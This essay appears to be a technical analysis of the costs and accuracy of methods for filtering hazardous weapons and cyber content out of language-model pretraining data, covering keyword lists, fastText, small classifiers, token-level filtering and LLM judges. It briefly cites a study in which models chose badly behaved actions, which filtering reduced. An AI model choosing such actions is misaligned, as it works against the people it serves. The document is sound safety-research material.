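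The list had 685 terms. Any one of 221 was enough to remove a document, including the names of AI companies and fictional robots, and general technical vocabulary. The rest removed a document only if it contained both one of 128 words for an intelligent machine or being and one of 336 words connected with harm, danger or motives. The two words could be anywhere in the document, so long documents were also more likely to be removed under this rule.

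Tice and colleagues put recall ahead of precision. They labelled 529 documents, 230 of which described AI systems or other non-human minds in conflict with people, and aimed for a keyword list that would catch all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for a shorter, later stage. They replaced the removed text by repeating some of the remaining documents.

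The keyword list's recall could be much lower on documents that discuss the subject in other words. Many of the 230 labelled documents came from a search for science-fiction terms, so a keyword list finds them easily. Tice and colleagues also designed the list around these same documents.

The filter was good enough for the experiment. The filtered model chose a badly behaved action over a well-behaved one 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model, and the two scored similarly on general ability tests. But Tice and colleagues say that a filter like this is probably unsuitable for production models. It would be wasteful for rarer content. If 0.2% of documents were hazardous and the list flagged 9.3%, at most about 2% of the flagged documents would be hazardous. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the filter would remove about 1.4 trillion, nearly all of them harmless.

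### Where words mislead

Much of what the Alignment Pretraining list flagged was about science, software, biology or the military, and some of its most frequent triggers suggest why. They included "transformers", which can mean neural networks or electrical equipment, and the combination of "MI" and "risk". On the list, "MI" presumably stands for machine intelligence, but in medicine it is the standard abbreviation for myocardial infarction (a heart attack), and articles on heart attacks often mention risk. FastText handles such words better because the rest of the article's vocabulary would outweigh a single abbreviation.

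Apart from bigrams, fastText ignores word order, so an account of why a technique is banned can look much like instructions for using it. It also averages across the whole document, which hides short passages. In a 20,000-word document, a hazardous passage of 200 words contributes only 1% of the average. Scoring each passage separately avoids this and takes hardly any more compute.

A keyword list misses a term that has been paraphrased, replaced with a synonym or trade name, or changed by a single letter in scanning. Chemistry is especially difficult because one compound can have several systematic names, common names and code numbers. Checking for these variants takes almost no extra processor time, but the developer has to think of them first. FastText can still use the surrounding words, although in its usual setup a word that never appeared in the training examples adds nothing to the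 score.

Other languages pose a similar problem. Translating 6,000 terms into 50 languages would produce a list of 300,000, and the search would take less than twice as long by Kanda and colleagues' timings. Checking the translations is harder, since a rare technical term in one language may be an everyday word in another ("mi" is Spanish for "my"). Japanese and Chinese don't put spaces between words, so the simple check for word boundaries fails. Olmo 3 largely avoided these difficulties by keeping only documents that a fastText model identified as English, which isn't an option for a multilingual model.

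Keyword lists are likely to work worse for cyber hazards than for biology, where many organisms and techniques have distinctive names. Computer code contains few ordinary words, because programmers join words together, abbreviate them and invent names. A tool for breaking into a network may also call the same standard functions as one for maintaining it. Even for the broad category of software development, 39% of the documents that Ettinger and colleagues' topic classifier selected belonged elsewhere.

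A keyword list can also remove far more of one group's writing than of another's. C4, a widely used web corpus, left out pages that contained any word on a list of obscenities. *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that this removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American Language. With a hazard list, the lost text would come from fields such as microbiology, toxicology and computer security.

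Removing only the offending lines can save some of this text. Gowtham and colleagues dropped the obscenity list from their system and added rules that delete individual lines. They ended up with 16% more text, and a model trained on it scored slightly higher on general tests, but they had also changed several other rules. The approach suits obscenities better than hazards, because deleting the lines that name a dangerous material could leave the rest of the instructions in the corpus.

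## Small neural classifiers

A small neural classifier processes words in context, so it can often tell instructions for a technique from an account of why governments ban it, but the developer has to pay for GPUs. Two groups have published figures for running such a model over a web-scale corpus. One needed 6,000 GPU-hours and the other about 90,000, both well above the estimate from the formula 2 × n × T.

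### From text to score

Most of these classifiers are encoders, models that turn text into lists of numbers, called vectors, rather than generate text. The software splits a document into tokens and looks up a starting vector for each, typically several hundred numbers long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector with information from the tokens before and after it. "Virus" starts with the same vector on a page about influenza and a page about computer security, but by the last layer the two vectors are far apart. The forward pass in the formula is one pass through all the layers.

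The program then condenses the token vectors into a single vector, h, usually by averaging them or by taking the vector of a special token at the start. A scoring head multiplies h by a set of weights, w, adds a constant, b, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

A linear classification head applied to a 768-number document embedding takes about 1,500 operations per document. Even a small encoder needs more than 200 billion operations to process 1,000 tokens, so the total compute hardly depends on what the head is trained to detect.

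Many older encoders accept at most 512 tokens at once, while ModernBERT accepts 8,192. A developer can truncate a longer document, which misses everything after the cut, or split it into chunks, score them all and combine the scores. EleutherAI flags a document if any chunk scores above the threshold. This can catch a short hazardous passage in a long text, but it also gives long texts more chances of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless chunks, and its mistakes fell at random, it would flag about 5% of harmless documents with ten chunks. Averaging the scores can miss a hazardous chunk, because nine harmless ones can pull the average below the threshold. To reduce false alarms, a developer can keep using the highest score but raise the threshold for documents with many chunks.

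A chunk boundary can also split a hazardous passage and leave the classifier with too little context on either side. Overlapping the chunks by a quarter prevents most such cases, but the classifier must process about a third more tokens.

### Three ways to produce a label

In a full fine-tune, training adjusts the encoder's weights as well as the head's, so the vectors come to reflect the distinction being learned. This takes little data if the distinction is broad. Chonkie's *qrater-web-base-v1.0*, a 2026 classifier that separates usable web pages from menus, adverts and login screens, has 0.6 billion parameters and was trained on 10,000 labelled pages. It agreed with the labels on 92.4% of held-out pages. Its four-billion-parameter teacher model agreed on 92.1% and ran at a sixth of the speed.

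The developer can also freeze the encoder and train only the head. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues did this in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) to build FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large open-weight model, rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They then used 410,000 of these ratings to train a head on Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, an encoder with about 110 million parameters. With a threshold of 3, the classifier had an F1 score of 82% against Llama's ratings on the remaining 50,000 pages.

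F1 combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The lower of precision and recall has the greater influence on F1. In the hypothetical corpus of one million documents, the lower threshold gave a precision of 18% and a recall of 90%, for an F1 of 0.30. The higher threshold gave 60% for both, for an F1 of 0.60. F1 treats missed hazards and wrongly removed chemistry papers as equally important, so a developer who worries more about missed hazards might still prefer the lower threshold.

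A frozen encoder takes as much compute to run as a fine-tuned one of the same size, but its outputs are easier to reuse. If the developer saves the vector for each document, a new head can score the saved vectors without another scan of the corpus. Separate heads for biology, chemistry and cyber could share one scan, and so could successive definitions of the same hazard. For 15 billion documents, vectors of 768 two-byte numbers would fill about 23 terabytes. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* describes the 15-trillion-token corpus behind FineWeb-Edu, which fills 44 terabytes, so the vectors would need about half as much storage. However, a head can use only the distinctions that the frozen encoder already makes.

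A third design writes its labels as text instead of using a classification head. In *Essential-Web v1.0*, Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, to output a short string of codes covering twelve categories, including subject, type of page and depth of reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family supplied the training labels. This design suits a developer who wants many labels at once, because the small model can imitate a shortened version of the large model's answers.

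Before fine-tuning, the small model's agreement with the reference labels was no better than chance. Afterwards, it averaged 0.71 on random web pages, compared with 0.74 for its teacher, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The gap was much larger for some labels. On whether a page contained leftover web code or similar clutter, the teacher scored 0.74 and the small model 0.27. This gap was partly due to the scale, on which a few errors can lower the score sharply when most pages have the same label. Hazard labels measured on this scale would have the same problem, since almost every page is harmless.

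Hojel and colleagues also tested how well the model found pages from hand-picked programming sites. It found 96% of them while selecting 5% of all pages. A fastText classifier, tested on a different sample of similar size, found only 25% while selecting 6%. Word counts are probably less weak than this gap suggests, because the fastText model was trained on software documentation and many of the hand-picked sites were forums.

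### What two web-scale scans cost

One of these classifiers rates educational quality, the other mostly labels topic and type, and neither detects hazards. Their compute use is still a good guide to what a hazard classifier would need, since a forward pass takes the same arithmetic whatever the label means.

Penedo and colleagues report that running their classifier over all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100-hours. At $2.74 to $3.53 an hour, that would cost $16,000 to $21,000, and 64 H100s could do it in about four days. The group used far more computing, an estimated 80,000 H100-hours, to train more than 70 test models for comparing ways of cleaning the corpus.

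Hojel and colleagues ran the Essential-Web labeller on 23.6 billion documents, or 24 trillion tokens. The run took about a week on 512 MI300X processors, or roughly 90,000 GPU-hours. If the MI300X, AMD's rival to the H100, cost as much to rent as an H100, the run would cost about $250,000. Essential AI's *Essential-Web* includes the labels for every document, so other groups can use them without repeating the scan.

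The second scan took more than nine times as many GPU-hours per trillion tokens as the first, although its model was less than five times as large and its processors were faster. The table compares both scans with the formula's estimates at 40% utilisation, using a peak speed of 1,307 trillion FLOP per second for the MI300X. The middle row is projected from the speed Hojel and colleagues measured when they gave their model a scoring head.

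| Scan | Formula, GPU-hours | Actual or projected | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FineWeb-Edu, scoring head | 2,300 | 6,000 | 2.6 |
| Essential-Web, scoring head (projected) | 12,800 | 35,000 | 2.7 |
| Essential-Web, written labels | 12,800 | 90,000 | 7.1 |

### Why the scans took longer than the formula predicts

Generating the labels accounts for much of the gap in the last row. It cut the speed from 189 documents per second on each GPU to 70, though it should have added only about 5% to the arithmetic, since the average document had 934 tokens and the average label string 51. The model generates tokens one at a time, so each generated token took about 30 times as much GPU time as each token read.

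The length of the answer can matter more than the size of the model. When Hojel and colleagues replaced the 32-billion-parameter model with the small one but kept the original answers, which averaged 791 tokens, speed rose only from 1.4 to 5.1 documents per second. Shortening the answers to 51 tokens made the small model ten times as fast, and dropping the written instructions added another 40%. The large model with short answers and no instructions processed 6.3 documents per second, more than the small model with long answers. They say a scoring head, which would have saved about 55,000 GPU-hours, is worth trying in future.

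Low utilisation explains the rest. If both classifiers processed every token, the scans with a scoring head reached only about 15% of the processors' peak speed. FineWeb-Edu's utilisation was probably lower, because its encoder accepts at most 512 tokens and the scan presumably truncated longer pages. If FineWeb's pages are about as long as Essential-Web's, the classifier processed at most half the text, and utilisation was below 8%.

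A slow network probably didn't hold up the GPUs, because FineWeb's 44 terabytes, spread over 6,000 GPU-hours, come to only about two megabytes per second for each GPU. Other possible causes are splitting the text into tokens on too few CPU cores and padding, the blank tokens added to short documents so that a batch has a uniform length. Sorting documents by length before batching removes most of the padding. The choice of software can also make a large difference. Chonkie measured 16 pages per second for the 0.6-billion-parameter classifier when a standard library processed pages one at a time on one GPU, and about 90 when a high-throughput program processed them in batches.

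Truncating documents is a reasonable way to save compute when judging quality or topic, which the opening of a page usually reveals, but it is less suitable for hazard filtering. For documents of more than 30,000 characters, the Essential-Web scan processed 10,000 characters each from the start, a random point in the middle and the end. Judging by average lengths, this reduced the text processed by only about 8%, because most web pages are short, but it skipped 90% of a 300,000-character document. A hazard filter should probably process the additional 8% as well.

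A sensible estimate for a filter that reads and scores whole documents is about 2.7 times the formula's result. Scanning 15 trillion tokens with the 0.4-billion-parameter classifier would then take about 23,000 H100-hours and cost about $62,000, compared with $23,000 at 40% utilisation. Careful engineering might eliminate much of the extra cost, but a group running such a scan for the first time shouldn't count on it.

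Labelling the training data can add a lot of compute or very little. At the measured speed, one pass of the 32-billion-parameter model over the 104.6 million documents that Hojel and colleagues labelled would take about 21,000 GPU-hours, nearly a quarter as many as the scan itself. They made two passes, though they also used the labels for other experiments. Later tests showed that about 12 million documents would have trained the small model equally well, which would take about 2,400 GPU-hours per pass. Rating the 460,000 pages that Llama labelled for FineWeb-Edu would take only about 50 H100-hours, not counting the time to process the instructions and write the ratings.

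### A classifier built for one subject

Both scans used an existing general-purpose model. For *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford trained their own model, which was better at recognising medical text, their stand-in for hazardous content.

Rathi and Radford needed labels for millions of single tokens, too many to write by hand. Instead, they ran Gemma 2 9B over a sample of text and fed its internal activity to a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into features. It produced about 16,000 features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of content. Claude 3.5 Haiku described each feature in words, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided which descriptions were medical. They then discarded features whose descriptions fitted poorly, which left 600.

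A token counted as medical if two or more of these features responded to it at least four standard deviations above average. The program then added any neighbouring token that activated at least one of the features, and repeated this until nothing changed. This second step is meant to mark whole phrases like "insert the catheter", where the first step alone might mark only "catheter".

Rathi and Radford labelled 128,000 documents in this way, about three quarters of them academic texts. Even if these averaged 5,000 tokens, running Gemma over them would take only about eight H100-hours. They drew 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, from the documents and used them to train a linear head on each of several frozen models. They avoided full fine-tuning because their labels contained errors, and a fully fine-tuned model can more easily learn misleading patterns. The table gives each classifier's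 F1 on held-out web pages, measured against the Gemma-based labels.

| Frozen model under the head | Total parameters | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | 0.812 |
| Small encoder trained on FineWeb-Edu | 65 million | 0.834 |
| Two-direction pair trained on FineWeb-Edu | 122 million | 0.880 |
| Same pair, half its training text from PubMed | 122 million | 0.877 |
| Larger pair | about 226 million | 0.885 |
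| Largest pair | about 448 million | 0.894 |

Each pair combines a left-to-right model with a right-to-left one, and the head receives both models' vectors for each token, concatenated. A left-to-right model alone cannot use the words that follow a token, which matters little for labelling a whole document but a great deal for labelling the token itself. By the training formula, at 40% utilisation, the largest pair would take about 34 H100-hours to train from scratch, or roughly $100.

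If each model in the largest pair has 224 million parameters, the two together are slightly larger than ModernBERT-large. The pair of 61-million-parameter models is therefore better evidence that a small classifier can outperform a larger one. It scored 0.880 with a combined size less than a third of ModernBERT-large's.

Rathi and Radford attribute the advantage to training on relevant text. A general encoder has to represent topics as varied as sport and shopping, and a linear head works well only if the encoder's vectors already separate the classes clearly. Educational web pages contain a lot of science and medicine, so a model trained on them should learn vectors that separate medical terms from similar ones.

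Their results support this only in part. F1 on the web pages hardly changed when half of the training text came from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. SciBERT and BioLinkBERT, two encoders pretrained on scientific or biomedical text, did worse than ModernBERT-large. The biggest gain in the table, from 0.834 to 0.880, came with the switch from an encoder trained to fill in hidden words to a pair of models trained to predict the next or previous word, but this switch also nearly doubled the number of parameters. The small models also had the advantage of being trained on FineWeb-Edu, the corpus the test pages came from. Fully fine-tuning ModernBERT-large might have narrowed the gap.

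The F1 of 0.894 would be lower for a rare hazard. The classifier was wrong on about 11% of tokens. If it made errors at that rate on harmless text and only 0.2% of tokens were hazardous, fewer than 2% of the tokens it flagged would be hazardous. To flag less harmless text, a developer would have to raise the threshold a long way and accept lower recall.

### Scoring tokens instead of documents

Scoring every token takes hardly any more GPU time than scoring the whole document, because the forward pass already produces a vector for each token, and a document classifier condenses these vectors. In the largest pair, the head adds about 3,600 operations per token to the roughly 900 million that the two models need.

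At one byte per score, token scores for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens fill 15 terabytes, while document scores fill about 15 gigabytes. Token scores also depend on the tokenizer, so a developer whose model uses a different one has to convert them. Rathi and Radford had to convert their Gemma-based labels, and they labelled one of their own tokens medical if a medical Gemma token covered any part of it.

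Filtering by token discards less harmless text than filtering by document. Rathi and Radford also trained a document classifier, using labels from Claude Sonnet 4. Its F1 was 0.941, higher than the token classifier's, but deciding whether a whole document is medical is an easier task. It flagged 18% of documents, and only about half of the tokens in them were medical by the Gemma-based labels, so removing those documents would discard about as much harmless text as medical text. In a 15-trillion-token corpus with the same mix and flagged documents of average length, that would be about 1.35 trillion harmless tokens. The document filter also leaves a lot of medical text behind, since only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens.

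Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models on text filtered at thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering left a model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute, compared with less than one seven-thousandth for token filtering.

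The advantage may be smaller for weapons-related text. Medical remarks appear on many kinds of pages, whereas a detailed laboratory protocol is more likely to fill most of a document. If 0.2% of documents were hazardous and half of their tokens harmless, keeping those tokens would save only 0.1% of the corpus. Token filtering would probably save more text when the classifier makes a false positive, because it might remove a few sentences of an ordinary chemistry paper instead of the whole paper.

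The developer must also decide how to handle flagged tokens, because cutting them out would join unrelated pieces of text. Rathi and Radford tried both leaving the tokens in place without training the model to predict them and replacing them with a placeholder. Leaving them in place keeps the surrounding sentences readable but lets the model process the unwanted words as context. Using placeholders removed medical ability more durably, and a model trained this way needed about four times as much medical text to recover that ability through fine-tuning. With either method, the flagged positions still use training compute, even though the model learns almost nothing from them.

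A sparse autoencoder may not have suitable features for a narrow hazard, so Rathi and Radford also tested labels that are easier to produce. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled whole sentences or documents, and each token took the label of its sentence or document. Token classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse than one trained on the detailed labels. They could also learn from a weak labeller. When a classifier built on a pair of 13-million-parameter models supplied the labels, the classifier built on the largest pair was more accurate than its labeller at scoring tokens but less accurate at scoring documents.

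## Large language models as judges

A large language model can apply a written definition of a hazard without further training, but it costs far more to run than a small classifier. At late-2026 prices, a cheap commercial model would cost about $60,000 to judge a trillion tokens, and a strong one more than $2 million. Developers therefore mostly use judges on samples, either to label training data for a smaller classifier or to check its output. The extra spending doesn't always improve the filter; when Anthropic added a judge to a hazard classifier that already worked, the results got worse.

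### From a definition to a label

The judge's prompt consists of instructions followed by the document. The instructions define the hazard and usually include examples, rules for borderline cases and the required answer format. Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2025) used this kind of prompt in *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* to have GPT-5 classify 143,933 passages by how they used the verb "consider". They tested the prompt on several random samples before the full run and checked another sample afterwards. The model classified more than 98% correctly, at a cost of about $104. Defining a hazard involves harder decisions, such as whether a textbook chapter or a history of a weapons programme counts.

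The model reads the whole prompt and then writes a label. A developer who wants a score with an adjustable threshold can compare the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. Asking the model how confident it is may work less well. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to sort web text by school grade and found that the model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy.

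The answer format needs testing too. In *PersianAnonymizer*, Shalchian, Amiri and Sadeghzadeh (2026) had three open-weight models mark personal details in customer messages. GPT-OSS-120B gave reliably readable answers only when the prompt contained no examples, while DeepSeek-V3 did so only when the prompt included them. In a scan of 12 billion documents, a 1% failure rate would leave 120 million to process again.

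A judge keeps no memory between requests, so without caching it would have to process the definition again for every document. Caching avoids most of this work if the definition comes before the document. In these models, the numbers computed for each token don't depend on later tokens, so the definition's numbers are the same for every document, and the software can store and reuse them.

Cached instructions still require some computation, because the model has to relate each token of the document to them. In the tests for *Essential-Web v1.0*, dropping the instructions increased speed even though caching was already on. A developer can also put several documents in one request so that the judge processes the definition once for all of them, but it may mix the documents up.

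### The price of a full scan

The price of judging one document is

cost = (d + c × p) × input price + a × output price

where d, p and a are the numbers of tokens in the document, the instructions and the answer, and c is the share of the normal price that the provider charges for cached tokens. The estimates below use documents of 1,220 tokens, the average in EleutherAI's corpus, with 2,000 tokens of instructions and a 10-token answer.

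Anthropic's *Pricing* lists batch prices of $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens for Claude Haiku 5.5, a model meant for tasks such as classification. Batch prices are half the normal rate and are for customers who can wait for their answers. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Luna. The much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 costs $2 for input and $10 for output. Cached tokens cost a tenth of the input price on Haiku 5.5 and a twentieth on Opus 5.5.

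| Judge, at batch prices | 1 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, instructions cached | $60,000 | $900,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, not cached | $134,000 | $2.0 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5, instructions cached | $2.2 million | $34 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5, not cached | $5.4 million | $80 million |

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest widely available model, would cost nearly twice as much as Opus 5.5 with caching. Even the cheapest option in the table would cost about 15 times the $62,000 estimated earlier for scanning 15 trillion tokens with a 0.4-billion-parameter classifier.

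A 100-token explanation for each document would add about a third to either model's cached price, and 1,000 tokens of reasoning would more than quadruple it. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token for prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, so splitting a book into parts is cheaper.

Li and colleagues estimated that labelling all 6.95 billion text samples in FineWeb-Edu with Gemini 3 Flash would cost about $46 million, or $0.0066 per sample, roughly 90 times the price per document of the cached Haiku 5.5 scan. The estimate is high partly because their scheme combined the votes of three sets of prompts and allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens. The cheapest set alone would have cost about $10 million. Instead of labelling the whole dataset, they labelled a subset with the judge and used it to train cheaper classifiers.

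Speed is another obstacle. Morin and Marttinen Larsson's run took just under 60 hours. At that pace, processing the roughly 820 million documents in a trillion tokens would take almost 40 years, so a full scan would need to run many requests at once. Anthropic limits how fast each customer can send requests, and anyone who needs more than its highest standard limit has to negotiate with its sales team, which might also offer a volume discount.

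### Running an open-weight judge

Renting processors to run an open-weight model saves little money compared with using a cheap commercial judge. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) estimates that running an 8-billion-parameter model on an A100, an older Nvidia processor, at $2.50 an hour costs about $0.05 per million tokens read and $0.23 per million written. These figures are almost exactly the batch price of Haiku 5.5. The estimate optimistically assumes that the A100 reads text at about three quarters of its peak speed.

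The table's costs for open-weight judges assume a price of $2.74 per GPU-hour. The first and last rows come from the formula at 40% utilisation and include only the cost of reading the documents. The other rows use speeds that Hojel and colleagues measured on MI300X processors for *Essential-Web v1.0*, and assume that MI300Xs cost as much to rent as H100s.

| Open-weight judge | 1 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
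|---|---:|---:|
| 8 billion parameters | $31,000 | $460,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 51-token answers, no instructions | $120,000 | $1.8 million |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 791-token answers | $530,000 | $8.0 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, 791-token answers | $1.4 million | $21 million |
| 70 billion parameters | $270,000 | $4.0 million |

At the same 791 tokens per answer, Haiku 5.5 would cost about $250,000 per trillion tokens, less than half as much as running Qwen2.5-32B. Opus 5.5 would cost about $10 million, seven times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Renting hardware therefore makes more sense for a group that wants a large judge and would accept an open-weight one.

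A larger judge isn't always more accurate. Hojel and colleagues compared several models' labels with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, again on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.80, Qwen2.5-32B 0.74 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen about 0.53. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 0.70, below the 32-billion-parameter one, and ran at less than half its speed.

These costs assume that the processors always have work waiting. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) puts the cost of running the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B on an H100 at $15.25 per million tokens at one request a second, 17.5 times the cost at full load. A corpus scan can avoid this extra cost by keeping the queue full, but a judge kept running to check occasional documents cannot. H100 rental prices also vary, mostly between $2 and $7 an hour, according to Narahari in *H100 Rental Price in September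 2026*. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists reserved H100s from Amazon at $5.97 an hour, a price that would more than double every figure in the table.

A group might still choose an open-weight judge for reasons other than price. It can keep using the same version indefinitely, so labels from different months stay comparable. It also avoids the safeguards of a commercial service, which may block some of the documents a hazard filter is meant to find. A developer who uses a commercial judge should set blocked documents aside for review rather than count them as harmless.

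### Anthropic's comparison of six methods

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic provide the most useful evidence on whether a judge is worth the compute it uses. In experiments published in August 2025, they tested six methods, some of them variants of one another, for detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Method | How it works | Model required |
|---|---|---|
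| Prompted classifier | A judge applies a written constitution | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small model learns from labelled examples | Much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Holdout loss | Two models predict the text, and the software compares their errors | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| fastText | A program weighs words and word pairs | Word-count model |
| Named entities | A program measures the density of listed names | None |

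The prompted classifier is a judge in the sense used here, and it was tested with two constitutions that focused on different aspects of the hazard. Holdout loss is a less direct method that compares two copies of a model, one of which is fine-tuned on harmful text or given examples of it in its prompt. If that copy predicts a document much better than the ordinary copy does, the document probably resembles the harmful text. Two large models have to process every document, so this method is unlikely to use less compute than a judge. FastText uses orders of magnitude less compute than the small fine-tuned model, and matching names uses the least.

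Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write some. It produced the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. A version without refusal training produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a public multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. The judge had the highest F1 score, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned classifier at 0.94. The researchers didn't score the list of names, which they had designed to catch only some of the harmful material.

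Chen and colleagues scanned the corpus with the fine-tuned classifier, which needed less compute, and then trained their pairs of models from scratch. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so it had as many documents as the unfiltered set. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). Random guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. They found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary chemistry and biology, though the mathematics results were noisy.

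The effect is real but modest. The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so it is unclear how much the same filter would lower the score of a far more capable model. Chen and colleagues also don't report how much text they removed.

They also tested two additions to the fine-tuned classifier. Flagging documents by listed names did not consistently improve results, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of those documents. Adding the judge as a second step gave worse results, with the resulting model scoring slightly higher on WMDP than one trained without any filter.

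Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Real documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones on which the judge had done so well. The definition of harm may also be too subtle to write into a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples. The synthetic test probably favoured the judge as well, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to recognise text it had written itself, and web pages and scientific papers rarely look like a model's answer to an exam question.

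The judge's 0.02 lead in F1 therefore did not justify the extra compute. Before using the judge, a developer should label a few hundred real documents from the corpus, including borderline ones, and check whether it outperforms the lower-compute classifier on them. A newer judge with a better definition might, since this result came from one experiment with a 2024 model.

The cost objection has weakened since then. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, still costs $1.50 per million input tokens in batches, or $1.5 million for a trillion tokens, not counting the prompt's instructions, but Haiku 5.5 would process the same text for $50,000. A company with a research corpus could afford that, but the money would be wasted if the judge misapplied the definition of hazardous content.

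### Training a classifier on a judge's labels

Distillation keeps the judge affordable by using it on only a sample of the corpus. The table shows how many documents four projects labelled this way and what the labelling would cost at today's batch prices, under the same assumptions as the full scans.

| Project | Documents labelled | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chonkie (page quality) | 10,000 | $0.70 | $27 |
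| EleutherAI (hazardous biology) | 75,000 | $6 | $210 |
| Penedo and colleagues (educational value) | 460,000 | $34 | $1,300 |
| Hojel and colleagues (subject and type) | 104.6 million | $7,700 | $290,000 |

Twelve million documents would have been enough for Hojel and colleagues' twelve categories. A hazard filter with a single category needs far fewer, so its developer can use the best judge available.

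*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that using GPT-5.2 to label 25,974 TikTok comments for hate speech cost $28, about a tenth of what human labellers would have cost. The prompt contained the same guidelines that the human labellers used.

Choosing the sample is harder than paying to label it. By the formula, labelling 75,000 documents would take about 31 H100-hours and cost less than $100. But if 0.2% of documents are hazardous, a random sample of that size contains about 150 hazardous examples. EleutherAI instead drew its 75,000 web documents from those that its keyword list had flagged, and the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled about 8,500 of them (11%) hazardous. A sample drawn this way contains no hazardous documents that the keyword list missed.

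EleutherAI also had thousands of expert-selected biology papers, and it used a smaller Llama model to rewrite some of them as lectures, exams and articles. The papers, the rewrites and the web documents labelled by the judge made up a training set of 198,184 documents. The web documents brought the training set closer to the text that the classifier would process. Papers alone would have represented that text poorly, because the same knowledge can appear on the web in many other forms.

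A small model trained on a judge's labels also learns the judge's mistakes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, only the token classifiers improved on a weak labeller, so a developer who filters whole documents has more reason to pay for good labels.

Using several judges doesn't necessarily produce a better classifier. Li and colleagues found that a classifier trained on labels from Gemini alone was more accurate than one trained on documents where Gemini and Llama agreed. They suspect that requiring agreement discarded the ambiguous documents, which a classifier learns most from. Adding two labelled examples per category to the judge's prompt roughly doubled the cost of labelling without making the judge more accurate.

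The slowest judge can produce the least useful labels. Shalchian and colleagues labelled 225,000 messages on eight H200 processors, which took 16 minutes with GPT-OSS-120B, 36 minutes with Qwen3-235B and 92 minutes with DeepSeek-V3. They then trained the same small model on each set of labels. The model trained on GPT-OSS's labels reached an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.76 for the better of two Qwen versions and 0.73 for DeepSeek. These scores may partly reflect the consistency of each judge's labels rather than their accuracy. Labelling the whole set took only 2 to 12 GPU-hours, so a developer can easily try several judges and keep the one whose labels produce the best classifier.

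### Reviewing flagged documents and auditing the filter

A judge can also review only the documents that a cheaper filter has flagged. If the filter flags 1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, the judge must read about 123 million documents. If these were of average length, reviewing them would cost $9,000 with Haiku 5.5 and $340,000 with Opus 5.5. Flagged documents tend to be longer than average, so the real costs would be higher. An open-weight judge with eight billion parameters can also serve as the last stage of such a cascade.

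This kind of review can only return documents to the corpus, so it cannot catch hazardous documents that the first filter missed. It saves harmless text that the first filter would have removed, up to 150 billion tokens in this example, but it also returns every hazardous document that the judge wrongly clears. If Chen and colleagues' second step worked this way, a judge that was too lenient with real documents would explain why that step did harm. A developer can limit the damage by letting the judge overrule the classifier only when the classifier's score was close to the threshold.

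For an audit, the judge reads random samples of the documents that the filter kept and those it removed. The first sample is used to estimate how much hazardous text got through, and the second to estimate how much harmless text was lost. Having Opus 5.5 read 10,000 documents would cost about $27, although a rare hazard may require a much larger sample. The experts' time to check the judge's answers is more expensive. They need to check some documents that the judge called harmless, as well as those it flagged, to find hazards it missed. The judge should also be a different model from the one that labelled the training data, because a model is likely to repeat its own mistakes.

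## Filtering in stages, with one pipeline's costs in full

A keyword search costs almost nothing but flags too much harmless text, and a judge is too expensive to run on a whole corpus. A cascade combines them by running the cheapest filter on every document and each costlier filter only on what the previous one flagged. With three stages, a developer could filter a 15-trillion-token corpus for about $20,000 in total, using a commercial judge only on the doubtful part. Judging the whole corpus would cost $900,000.

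### Costs add up, but recalls multiply

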